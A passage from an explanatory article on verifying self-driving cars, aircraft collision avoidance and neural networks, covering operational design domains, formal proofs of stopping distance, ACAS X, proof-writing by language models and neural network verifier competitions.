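Here the missing assumption was a dry road, and simple arithmetic was enough to find it. Relating a neural network's performance to an accident rate is harder, because the network's errors are measured per image and the target accident rate is set per hour. Suppose a network misses a pedestrian in one image out of a hundred and processes ten images a second. If the errors were independent, the chance of missing the same person for a full second would be 0.01¹⁰, which is negligible. But the network may miss someone in a dark coat at dusk in every image, so the average error rate is not enough to calculate the accident rate.

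Leahy and colleagues add that engineers describe perceiving, deciding and acting in different terms, and that translating between these descriptions is difficult even when each can be verified separately. They call for research on how to check that a division is correct and complete. Sifakis is more pessimistic. He reproduces a list of 28 competencies for self-driving cars from the California PATH project, including responding to citizens who direct traffic after a crash, and writes that the difficulty of dividing them all into formal properties seems insurmountable. He offers no proof, and some items, such as following the car in front, look far easier to handle than others.

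### "Careful and competent" driving

Some requirements come from law and social expectations, rarely in a form that an engineer can check. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to prepare a Statement of Safety Principles, and the transport secretary must have particular regard to it when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The government's draft, published in the consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026), requires self-driving vehicles to be as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The government considers this a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted.

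The government's 2025 call for evidence produced no clear definition of the phrase, and members of the public who discussed it in workshops often found it somewhat ambiguous. The draft therefore sets out ten principles, based mostly on behaviour. For example, vehicles should obey traffic laws and the Highway Code, adapt to the weather and behave predictably. They should also "predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively". The three-metre formula covers only a small part of that principle, since it would not make a car slow down for the children on the pavement.

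The government considered a numerical standard, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. It decided against one partly because early British deployments will be too small to yield statistically significant results, and because collision data can be collected only after a vehicle has been on the road. The decision seems right, given how many miles such comparisons take. But it leaves officials to judge whether a manoeuvre was "timely and contextually appropriate", which they may disagree about.

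The draft also relies on the government's reasoning that if each vehicle behaves as a careful and competent driver would, the vehicles will collectively be as safe as such drivers, and road safety will improve. This is plausible, but a car could behave well in every scenario an examiner tries and still make rare mistakes that no careful person would make. The annual monitoring that the Act requires may reveal these mistakes later.

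The Dutch vehicle authority defines a careful and competent driver, at least for automated lane keeping, as one proficient enough to enter the national training programme for driving examiners. In Britain, some respondents to the consultation wanted firmer wording and others wanted more flexibility. Clinch and Chamberlayne, in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, report their law firm's objection that "being considerate around" vulnerable people sounds weaker than the standard it is supposed to express. The technology trade association techUK supports the behavioural approach, but wants officials to apply the principles flexibly and the government to issue further guidance.

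The Statement is still a draft. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the Act is expected to be fully implemented in the second half of 2027, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The transport department must still analyse the responses, and Parliament must approve the final version before it takes effect (techUK, *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*).

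### The operational design domain

The wet road fell outside the assumed conditions, which carmakers set out in the operational design domain. According to the car industry's definition, which Leahy and colleagues quote, the domain can cover weather, place, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road.

In the example, the builder might define the car's operating domain as the mapped streets of one town, in daylight, on dry roads, at up to 50 km/h. Suppose a shower has ended and most of the street has dried, but the surface under a row of trees is still wet. If the builder defined "dry" as "no rain is falling", the car is inside its domain and may need 34 metres to stop where it can see only 30. If "dry" means a surface on which the tyres can brake at 7 m/s², the car is outside its domain under the trees, but it cannot easily detect this until it brakes hard.

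Seshia and colleagues advise builders to look for assumptions that guarantee the requirement and that the system can monitor while it runs, even if this means assuming more than necessary. In this case, the builder could require that no rain has fallen for two hours. A car can check that against weather records, but it will stay parked on many days when the streets are already dry. Under the British draft, a vehicle should similarly recognise its limits and have a strategy for when it may exceed them, which requires checks during operation.

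A narrower operating domain makes an autonomous car's behaviour easier to predict, because tests and proofs have fewer conditions to cover, but it also makes the car less useful. In a town where the roads are wet for a third of the time, a car restricted to dry roads is idle for at least that third. Rain can start during a journey, so the builder still has to verify some behaviour outside the domain, even if it is only pulling over.

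Another option is to allow wet roads at a lower speed. At 45 km/h, braking at 4 m/s², the car needs about 29 metres to stop, which is just within the range of its sensors. Trips take a little longer in the rain, but the service can keep running. However, the prediction now depends on the car always being able to brake at 4 m/s² on wet roads, which a layer of wet leaves might prevent.

### Conditions nobody listed

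Some operating conditions are much harder to anticipate than others. An engineer who thinks of wet roads will probably also think of leaves. Girard-Satabin and colleagues recall a crash in which the camera of a partially self-driving car failed to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky, and the driver died. They think it would be difficult for a person to come up with this test case, because it depends on particular surroundings and a particular driving situation occurring together.

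White trucks and bright skies are both common, so the danger came from the combination. Twenty conditions with five possible values each can combine in about 95 trillion ways, far too many to test. But there are only 4,750 possible pairs of values from different conditions, and a builder could test all of them in simulation. Those tests would include a white truck against a bright sky if truck colour was one of the listed conditions.

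Grimm and colleagues count a missing assumption or scenario as a failure of testing. They mostly blame the developer, but sometimes also the customer for not describing every intended use. Sifakis argues that no amount of diligence would be enough, because a car's surroundings are too open for anyone to predict every bad situation, even if the car is no more automated than an aircraft. He would give up trying to guarantee trustworthiness at the design stage alone.

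Builders can reduce the problem by listing the conditions they permit and treating everything else as outside the domain. If the list requires a dry road, a snowstorm is outside the domain even if nobody considered snow. But this works only for the variables on the list. A domain defined by place, daylight, road surface and speed would have included the white truck, because all four could have been within their limits.

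## Formal proof and designs built to be proved

Once engineers have a precise requirement and a list of operating conditions, they can try to prove that a system meets the requirement whenever those conditions hold. Such a proof also covers situations too rare to turn up in any practical test, as long as the mathematical model includes them.

### Four ways to prove a property

*Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, by Fisher, Collins and colleagues, calls model checking the most popular form of formal verification. An engineer supplies a property written in temporal logic and a model consisting of a finite number of states and the possible steps between them. The model checker explores every state the model can reach. It either confirms the property or returns a counterexample, a sequence of steps that ends in a violation.

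*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes how researchers used model checking on the decision-making of Care-O-bot, a robot assistant in a sensor-equipped house at the University of Hertfordshire. Such a robot might have one rule that sends it to recharge when its battery is low and another that makes it remind its owner to take medicine. A model checker might find a sequence in which the battery runs low before every reminder, so the owner never hears one.

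The main difficulty with model checking is the number of possible states. Thirty variables with two values each give about a billion states, and each additional one doubles the number. Speeds and distances vary continuously, so engineers usually have to group their values into a limited number of ranges before checking the model.

Theorem proving uses symbolic reasoning, so one argument covers every speed. A person states definitions, assumptions and a claim, then builds a proof in small steps. A program called a theorem prover checks each step against the rules of logic and accepts the theorem only when the proof is complete. An unfinished proof does not show that the claim is false, because the person may not have found the right argument.

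Reachability analysis is useful for motion. Given a range of starting states, the equations of motion and limits on whatever is uncertain, it computes a region that contains every state the system could reach. Suppose a car is travelling at 9 to 11 metres per second, takes at most half a second to react, and has brakes that slow it by 4 to 6 m/s². The furthest it can go before stopping is 11 × 0.5 + 11²/(2 × 4), or about 20.6 metres, so it will stop before reaching an obstacle 21 metres away. For complicated systems, the exact region is too hard to find, so tools usually compute a slightly larger one. If that region overlaps an obstacle, the system may be unsafe, or the overlap may be a false alarm caused by the extra area.

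Synthesis produces a controller from a requirement and a model of the environment, instead of checking one that somebody has written. The controller it produces meets the requirement whatever the modelled environment does. If no such controller exists, a synthesis tool can sometimes show this. For example, no controller can always reach its destination and obey the three-metre rule if pedestrians in the model can step out at any distance.

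Some synthesis methods rebuild a robot's controller as the robot learns more about its surroundings. Lyons, Arkin and colleagues object in *Performance Verification for Robot Missions in Uncertain Environments* that nobody can then verify the program in advance. This matters if a commander has to decide before the mission whether to send the robot.

### Proving that a car can stop

Engineers can prove the stopping-distance formula behind the pedestrian rule. A car travels at v metres per second towards an obstacle d metres ahead, with reaction time τ and braking b. The claim is that it stops in time if:

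vτ + v²/(2b) ≤ d

The proof has three steps:

1. While the car is reacting, it travels vτ metres.
2. After s seconds of braking its speed is v − bs, so it stops when s = v/b. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it travels (v/2) × (v/b) = v²/(2b) metres.
3. The total is vτ + v²/(2b). If this is no more than d, the car comes to rest without passing the obstacle.

At 10 m/s, with half a second to react and braking at 5 m/s², the car needs 5 + 10 = 15 metres to stop. On a wet road where it can brake at only 2.5 m/s², it needs 5 + 20 = 25 metres. If the obstacle is 15 metres away, the car hits it at about 7 m/s, or 25 km/h. This collision doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes the car can brake at 5 m/s².

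A real controller does not make just one decision to stop. It decides again and again, and may speed up in between. Fulton, Hunt and colleagues give a theorem for this case in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*. A car approaches a stop sign d metres ahead, and at least every τ seconds its controller chooses either to brake at b or to accelerate at A. It may accelerate only if:

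2bd ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aτ² + 2τv)

If A is zero, this is the stopping formula multiplied by 2b. If the car can accelerate at 2 m/s², it needs 17.35 metres instead of 15, because it may be travelling at 11 m/s by the time it can next brake.

The theorem is that the car never passes the sign, no matter how many choices the controller makes. Nobody can check an unlimited number of choices one by one, so the proof uses an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step. Here the invariant is v² ≤ 2bd, which means the car could still stop in time if it braked now. The theorem assumes the invariant is true at the start. If the car brakes, both sides of the inequality shrink at the same rate, so it stays true. If the car accelerates, the controller's rule ensures the invariant will still be true up to τ seconds later. Since v² is never negative, d cannot be negative,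 so the car has not passed the sign.

### The gap between model and machine

Fulton and colleagues list three assumptions behind proofs of this kind:

1. The system already has a symbolic description of its surroundings. In the example, the controller simply has the sign's position.
2. The designer knows in advance which actions the vehicle and everyone else might take. The model can leave open which action they will choose, but it must not omit a possible one.
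3. The designer knows the laws of motion well enough to predict how each action changes position and speed.

A real car has to find the sign in camera images. The stopping formula also assumes that the obstacle stays still, but a pedestrian may move. The wet road violates the assumption about motion.

Engineers can make an assumption more cautious so that the theorem covers more cases. If they prove that the car stops for every braking deceleration b of at least 2.5 m/s², the proof covers the wet road as well as the dry one. But with 15 metres of clear road, the car may drive no faster than 7.5 m/s, instead of 10 m/s. It has to drive this slowly on dry days too, unless it can tell reliably whether the road is wet.

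Widening the model works only for things that somebody has thought of. Fisher and colleagues consider it impossible to model the real world accurately in a finite way, so any simplified description is likely to be wrong somewhere and need refinement. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, calls the difference between the designers' models and the real world the "reality gap". He also cites a field test of a robot that exposed 33 bugs. A low-fidelity simulation could reproduce all but one of them, but even a single missed bug could be fatal.

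Fulton and colleagues argue against relying on statistics alone. A purely statistical case, they say, would need an unrealistic amount of driving and would have to start again after even a slight modification. A modified system may need a new proof too, but a proof in symbols can still hold after some changes. For example, if a manufacturer fits different brakes, the stopping theorem still applies as long as engineers measure the new value of b.

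They also tried letting a system correct its own model of motion. Their program FOSSIL⁺ was given its possible actions but had to learn their effects. The restrictions it derived on its actions were far better than those based on the designers' initial assumptions. A simpler remedy, penalising a learning program each time it attempted an unsafe action, reduced performance and did not make it avoid danger. These were exploratory experiments in an Atari game, so they are weak evidence about cars.

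### A proof about aircraft collision avoidance

The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to warn pilots of a possible collision and advise them to climb, descend or refrain from either. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) describe verifying part of the system in close collaboration with its developers. The advice comes from a table computed in advance by weighing the estimated collision risk against the disruption each warning causes. In flight, the system looks up the situation and interpolates between the nearest entries.

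The requirement was that another aircraft, the intruder, should never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. No system can guarantee this in every situation, because two aircraft may already be too close to escape. Checking the table directly was also infeasible, since one of its two parts had about 38 million points. The team therefore asked when a given piece of advice is safe:

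- For each kind of advice, they derived a formula for the positions and speeds from which following it avoids the intruder.
- They proved with the theorem prover KeYmaera that the aircraft stay apart as long as every piece of advice satisfies its formula, however often the advice changes.
- They compared the formulas with the advice in the table, point by point.

To illustrate such a formula, suppose two aircraft are flying head-on at the same height and closing at 800 knots. One pilot is advised to climb at 1,500 feet per minute and immediately accelerates upward at a quarter of gravity. The aircraft takes about 5.6 seconds to gain 100 feet, so the intruder must be at least 8,000 feet away when the advice comes, including a horizontal margin of 500 feet. If the pilot flies level for five seconds before responding, the distance grows to nearly 15,000 feet. The team's full model is stricter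 because it also allows for a pilot who moves in the wrong direction during the delay.

The proof makes Fulton's three assumptions. It assumes that the system measures the positions and speeds of both aircraft perfectly. It also assumes that the intruder keeps a constant speed and direction, and that the pilot who receives the advice does not turn. Finally, it assumes that this pilot starts to comply within five seconds, with at least a given acceleration. Jeannin and colleagues justify the straight paths by arguing that most planes fly straight most of the time. The result is therefore useful for ordinary flight, but it does not cover encounters in which an aircraft is turning. Pilots also do not always follow the advice. A longer paper by Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016), mentions the 2002 collision over Überlingen, which happened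 after the predecessor of ACAS X and air traffic control gave conflicting instructions.

The comparison identified parts of the table where the advice was provably safe and others where it conflicted with the theorem. A conflict did not always mean danger, because the 2015 model rejected any advice that would be unsafe if the pilot followed it forever, even if ACAS X would have corrected it a few seconds later. Jeannin and colleagues therefore proved further formulas for advice that later advice can correct, and used them to find unexpected behaviour in the system. They reported their findings to the developers, who could still change the design.

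The proof was laborious because the team worked out the boundaries of the safe regions by hand. Automatic methods tend to produce formulas that are very large and hard to interpret. The proof also leaves out the advice for encounters with several aircraft, and the corrections that ACAS X makes in flight when the ground is near or when the other aircraft also carries the system. However, it does not depend on a particular version of the table, so when the developers change the table, engineers can keep the theorem and repeat only the comparison. *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) continued the work with a logic for games, in which a proof can treat some of the choices as an opponent's.

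### Designing for proof

Jeannin and colleagues observe that industrial systems are rarely designed for verification. The developers of ACAS X, for example, optimised its table for use in flight, and the people verifying it had to find a way around the table's size. A builder who wants a proof can design the system for verification from the start.

One option is to separate decisions from control. Fisher and colleagues propose putting the high-level decisions that a driver, pilot or operator used to make into one component, which they call an agent. In a car, the agent would decide whether to overtake, while other software kept the car in its lane and worked the brakes. Because the agent chooses among a limited number of actions, a model checker may be able to check all its decisions without also modelling physical details such as the tyres.

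Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, recommend making this component a "rational agent", a program with explicit goals, beliefs and intentions. Its beliefs are just the information about the world it currently has on record. An engineer can then check a property such as "if the agent believes that someone is in the car's path, it never chooses to accelerate". Explicit beliefs also help investigators, because two cars might do the same thing for different reasons and need different repairs. The paper contrasts a car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit on record with one that speeds because this seems the only way to avoid an accident.

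Lyons and colleagues object that a robot's beliefs may not match what actually happens. Engineers might verify that a bomb-disposal robot has cut the power wire without verifying that the bomb has not exploded. They are right that such a proof leaves this gap. But when a builder divides a requirement among sensing, planning and braking, the proof can still cover the planning, and engineers can concentrate their tests on sensing and braking.

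A system is also easier to prove correct when its components pass each other less information. If perception passes the agent five yes-or-no facts, there are only 32 possible inputs at any moment, whereas the possible camera images are too many to list. But a narrow interface also discards information. An agent that learns only that there is an obstacle ahead has to respond to a plastic bag as it would to a child, so the car may brake hard unnecessarily.

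Luckcuck advises builders to use explicit rules for high-level decisions in safety-critical systems and to confine machine learning to tasks such as vision. The architecture should stop a mistake in the learned component from spreading, which is easiest if the mistake has a known limit. If a learned component estimates the distance to an obstacle and is never wrong by more than two metres, the car from the stopping proof needs a reading of at least 17 metres instead of 15, and the rest of the proof stays the same. If the component can miss the obstacle altogether, no extra margin is enough. Proofs about the network can establish some limits of this kind, though not yet for everything a camera might see.

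Fulton and colleagues used this division in FOSSIL, the predecessor of FOSSIL⁺. FOSSIL learned to play the Atari game Road Runner from screen images, while a formal rule restricted its moves. The bird in the game has to collect seed and avoid a car and a coyote. The formal model contained the car and the coyote but no seed, because seed affects only the score. FOSSIL could therefore learn to pursue a goal that nobody had formalised, without weakening the safety rule. It located the objects by comparing the screen with stored pictures of them, and Fulton and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not ensure that this step is reliable.

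### Predicting a mission that allows one attempt

Some missions call for a probability of success rather than a yes or no answer. *Getting it Right the First Time* (Arkin, Lyons and colleagues) describes a project for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency on robots that search buildings for biological and other weapons of mass destruction. Wheels slip and sensors are noisy, so a proof that accounts for this could not show that such a robot always succeeds. The project's performance guarantee is the probability that a given program will complete its mission with a given robot in a given environment.

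The guarantee covers the mission program only. Let U be the time the mission takes and u the time allowed, and let S mean that the hardware, the robot's underlying software, the communication link and the operator all do their part. The chance that the whole mission succeeds is then:

P(U ≤ u | S) × P(S)

If each of these four supporting parts works independently with probability 0.97, the probability that all four work, P(S), is about 0.89. A mission program with a 95% guarantee then has only an 84% chance of success.

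Designers build a mission by connecting ready-made behaviours, such as "go to this point", in a graphical editor. The verification tool combines the program with models of the robot, its sensors and the building, then works out how one cycle of the whole system changes each variable. If a robot at position p moves at speed v for t seconds, its next position is p + vt. The tool replaces such single values with probability distributions, based on measurements of how far real robots stray, and follows them from cycle to cycle. This avoids listing every possible state, which would be the obstacle for a model checker.

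In one of the project's experiments, a robot had to drive up a ramp, enter a building and follow a long hallway to a particular room. The tool predicted success in 72% of runs, and the robot succeeded in 28 out of 40, or 70%. In another, the robot had 60 seconds to find a red bucket that stood in for the weapon. The tool predicted success in 85% of runs, and the robot succeeded in 83% of 106 trials. The agreement is less precise than it looks, because 28 successes in 40 runs are compatible with a true success rate of about 55% to 82%. More impressively, the tool also predicted where on the route to the room the robot was most likely to fail.

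Lyons and colleagues later tested a two-robot mission in a laboratory with one to three obstacles in varying places. They ran 100 trials and compared the results with the predictions only after completing both. The tool predicted no chance of both robots finishing within half a metre of their goals, and certain success with a tolerance of two metres. Near the edge of the range where it predicted certain success, the measured success rate was 99%. Between the two extremes, some predictions for finishing on time differed significantly from the measurements.

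A designer can use such predictions before anyone takes a risk. If a mission falls in the uncertain range, the designer can change the robots or the speed limits until the prediction improves, or abandon the mission. A 72% chance of reaching the room would hardly be acceptable with a real weapon inside. However, the team had calibrated the robots for the surfaces used in these experiments, so the results do not show that the predictions would be as good in a building full of rubble.

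### Proofs that language models write

Proofs about software can cover the code itself, but they take a great deal of skilled work. The best-known example is the proof of seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the core program that controls what other programs on a computer can do. *PROMISE* (2026) describes the seL4 proof as the first machine-checked proof of functional correctness for a complete general-purpose kernel. It connects an abstract specification of what the kernel should do to the kernel's C code. This narrows the gap between the model and the program, whereas the ACAS X theorem is about a model of aircraft and pilots.

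Language models might do much of this work, and proof is an unusually safe task to give them because a theorem prover rejects any proof with a faulty step, even one that a person might overlook. *PROMISE* uses a language model to search for a proof in small steps, and the search succeeds only if the prover Isabelle can replay the finished proof.

In early 2026, several papers reported trying language models on seL4, including *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026). In an example from *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), two reasoning models identified a theorem as coming from seL4 but misused a specialised proof command that the human proof relied on. Even after the researchers fed the prover's error messages back to the models several times, the new proofs failed. The researchers chose this example to motivate their own method,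 so it does not show how often models fail.

*Vero* (August 2026), a benchmark, sets AI agents the broader task of writing both the code and the proofs for software with several interdependent modules, in the proof language Lean 4. The agents available at the time fell short. Results may improve quickly, because the prover gives agents immediate and reliable feedback on every attempt.

If language models do improve, they will mainly reduce the labour of writing proofs and repairing them after each change to the code. That could make proof practical for many more systems, but it would do little to reduce the rest of the work. A language model could probably prove the stopping theorem, which needs only school algebra, but somebody still has to find out whether the road allows braking at 5 m/s².

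Writing a correct specification also remains difficult. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) separately tests how well AI agents turn informal requirements into formal specifications, which is a different skill from proving that code meets them. People curated the specifications in the *Vero* benchmark, but some still contained errors. Agents could challenge a specification by proving that no program could satisfy it, or challenge the reference code by proving it incorrect, and the curators corrected the mistakes these challenges exposed. Such challenges can reveal contradictions, but they cannot detect a consistent specification that describes the wrong behaviour, such as the first version of the pedestrian rule, which set no deadline for stopping.

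## Proving properties of neural networks

After training, a neural network is a fixed mathematical function, so engineers can try to prove statements about it as they would about any other program. The ACAS X team worked out the proof for its safe regions by hand, but nobody can do that for a network, because it consists of thousands or millions of numbers that mean little individually. Programs called verifiers have to find the proof automatically.

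### What a verifier has to show

Most of the networks that people try to verify contain rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total z:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

If z is positive, the unit is active and outputs z. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. Training sets the weights and constants.

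A statement about a network f has two parts. The input region X is a set of inputs, usually a range for each number the network receives. The output property P is a condition on the result, such as "the first score is the highest". The verifier tries to show that:

∀x ∈ X: P(f(x))

A counterexample here is an input in the region whose output violates the property.

A verifier is sound if every statement it reports as proved is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. A sound but incomplete verifier sometimes stops without an answer, which does not mislead anyone, whereas an unsound verifier can approve a dangerous network.

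An unsound method can report many properties as proved when they are false. SobolBox, for example, samples inputs and then searches for extreme outputs, and it reports a property as proved if it finds no violation. Its developer says openly that such results are unsound. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) gives SobolBox's results in an annual contest between verifiers, where it reported proving 795 of 1,080 statements about small networks that classify sentences. The winning tool found counterexamples to 647 of the 1,080, so at least 362 of SobolBox's claims were wrong.

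### An example with two hidden units

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. It has two hidden units and adds their outputs:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose a builder wants to prove that y is at most 1.5. The method that needs the least computation is interval arithmetic, which calculates the range of each quantity in turn through the network. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of h₂, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because interval arithmetic doesn't account for the fact that the two units can never both be positive.

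Splitting the problem into two cases restores the connection. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, then h₂ is zero and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₂ is larger, then h₁ is zero and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. These cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 1 and the property is true.

In a larger network, a verifier may have to check separate cases for each unit being active or inactive. With n units there are up to 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Exact methods therefore need much more computation as networks grow.

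Good verifiers avoid most of the splitting by using better bounds. Between z = −1 and z = 1, a straight line lies on or above the ReLU curve:

ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2

Applying this to both units gives h₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2. Adding these bounds cancels the inputs and gives y ≤ 1 without any splitting. In deeper networks the gap between line and curve grows from layer to layer, so the bound may again be too loose. The verifier then splits one uncertain unit, computes new bounds for each half, and continues until it has settled every branch. This method, called branch and bound, is much faster when the input region is small, because most units then stay either active or inactive throughout the region and don't need to be split.

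### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced the verifier Reluplex in 2017. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear inequalities. Reluplex lets a candidate solution temporarily violate some ReLU equations, repairs the violations one at a time, and splits a unit only when repairs keep failing.

The method was tested on ACAS Xu, a version of the collision-avoidance system made for unmanned aircraft, in which neural networks replace a large lookup table. There are 45 networks, each with 300 hidden units in six layers. The five inputs describe the positions and speeds of the two aircraft, and each of the five outputs is the score for one piece of advice, such as a strong right turn. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

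The researchers formulated ten properties. One was that if the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn. Reluplex proved this property and several others, and found counterexamples to some. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the original run times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete. This means that anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly, but nobody knows a method that is fast at deciding in every case whether one exists. Their argument turns a well-known hard problem into a question about a network. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for a list of variables satisfies every clause of a formula, where a clause might be "a or b or c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, one ReLU unit can evaluate the clause:

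1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

One ReLU unit can be used to compute a value that is 1 if at least one variable is true and 0 if all are false. A second unit can detect values that are neither 0 nor 1, because x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero only at those two points. With enough of these units, a network can be built that produces a certain output exactly when a logical formula has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such formula.

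That result is about the worst case, and practical networks are often easier to verify. The 2025 competition used the same ten properties on ACAS Xu, checking some on all 45 networks, which gave 186 statements with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools settled all of them, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47. Part of the improvement since 2017 comes from faster hardware, but better bounds helped a great deal. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, who work on the tool that has won the competition every year since 2021, still describe formal verification as slow in *Clip-and-Verify*.

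### What current tools can prove

That tool, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. In 2025 it settled 2,575 of the 2,699 statements in the main part of the competition, or 95%. The figure flatters the field somewhat, since 1,080 of the statements were the ones about small sentence classifiers. Its results on individual benchmarks vary widely:

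| Benchmark | What the statements are about | Parameters | Time limit per statement | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Advice to aircraft | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| SafeNLP | Classifying reworded sentences | 4,000 | 20 s | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Labels of slightly altered images | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| TinyImageNet | Labels of slightly altered images | 3.6 million | 100 s | 137 | 38 | 25 |
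| ViT | The same, for small transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Traffic signs | Labels of slightly altered signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| VGGNet-16 | Labels after changes to one or more pixels | 138 million | at most 20 min on average | 17 | 1 | 0 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard the network is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled every statement about VGGNet-16, partly because some of them allowed only a single pixel to change, but it could not settle more than a third of the statements about transformers with one two-thousandth as many parameters. Transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs.

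These percentages come from selected images, so they don't measure how often a proof would succeed on ordinary ones. The CIFAR-100 benchmark's designers removed images that a simple method could verify, to make the contest harder. The transformer benchmark also left out images for which a standard attack had found a counterexample.

Builders can train a network in ways that make it easier to verify. One of the 2025 benchmarks includes networks whose training penalised loose bounds as well as wrong answers, to reduce the work of verifying them later. This is another example of designing a system to make proof easier, but it restricts what training can produce.

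The 2026 competition was larger, with 13 tools, up from seven, and 3,618 statements about 553 networks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). α,β-CROWN won again, and Vibecheck came second. Two people at Stony Brook University produced Vibecheck in two months by having a language model write the code. A new format for stating properties lets people compare two runs of one network, or the outputs of different networks, so a builder can ask whether a larger input always leads to a larger output.

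### Robustness around a single image

Most of the image benchmarks concern adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input that alter the network's answer, though a person would hardly notice them. Someone can search for such changes deliberately, for example to make a car misread a sign. A network is locally robust at an image x₀ if no change up to size ε alters its answer:

∀x: ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε ⇒ f(x) = f(x₀)

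The expression ‖x − x₀‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value. In the transformer benchmark, ε is 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale. Each of an image's 3,072 values can go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, so a proof covers up to 3³⁰⁷², or about 10¹⁴⁶⁶, digital images, which is too many to test one by one.

But all these images look alike, and there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images of that size. Proofs for ten thousand sampled photographs would therefore cover only a tiny neighbourhood around each one. They would not cover the next photograph, even one showing the same pedestrian a moment later.

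Local robustness also does not show that the answer is right. A network that answers "no pedestrian" to every image is perfectly robust on every input. Competition benchmarks can compare the answer with a human-supplied label, but a car on the road has no such label. The two transformers in the benchmark were wrong on about four in ten unaltered images.

High accuracy in a test does not imply robustness. Two of the three networks in the traffic-sign benchmark recognised over 95% of the German signs in their test data, and the third recognised about 82%, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 43 of the 45 statements about them. The networks were of an unusual type that stores most values as plus or minus one, so other sign-recognition networks may do better.

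Images can also vary in ways other than pixel changes. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* mentions work by Pei and colleagues on whether a network's steering angle is robust to rotating the image. The MetaRoom benchmark for indoor robots tests whether a classifier's answer stays the same when the camera moves. This is much closer to what a builder wants to know, and α,β-CROWN settled 99 of the benchmark's 100 statements. However, the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

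Some benchmarks cover more variety by placing a learned image generator in front of the network. In one, a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that control the scene's appearance. A proof then covers every image the generator can produce for those settings, but not every real view of the taxiway. Six of the seven tools in 2025 settled all 60 statements.

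### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can give a guarantee for a network of any size, because it uses only the network's answers, not its internal structure. To classify an image, the builder adds random noise to every pixel value, records the network's answer, repeats this many times and takes the most common answer. The guarantee applies to the new classifier formed by this majority vote, not to the original network.

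Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the network gives the winning answer on a noisy copy with probability p, which is more than one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the winning answer stays the same for every image within a distance of:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, and the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The formula works because moving the image slightly moves its cloud of noisy copies slightly. The old and new clouds overlap so much that an answer the network gives often in one cannot be rare in the other.

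For pixel values from 0 to 1, with σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. An attacker who changed all 3,072 values in an image equally could shift each by between two and three brightness steps without changing the vote.

The guarantee is probabilistic because the builder has to estimate p from a sample of noisy copies, much as testers estimate a failure rate. If p were below 0.99, the chance that 688 noisy copies would all give the same answer would be less than one in a thousand. If all 688 do agree, the builder can claim the radius of 0.58 with 99.9% confidence. The remaining 0.1% is the risk that the sample was misleading. Neither percentage is the probability that the answer is right or that the system will have an accident.

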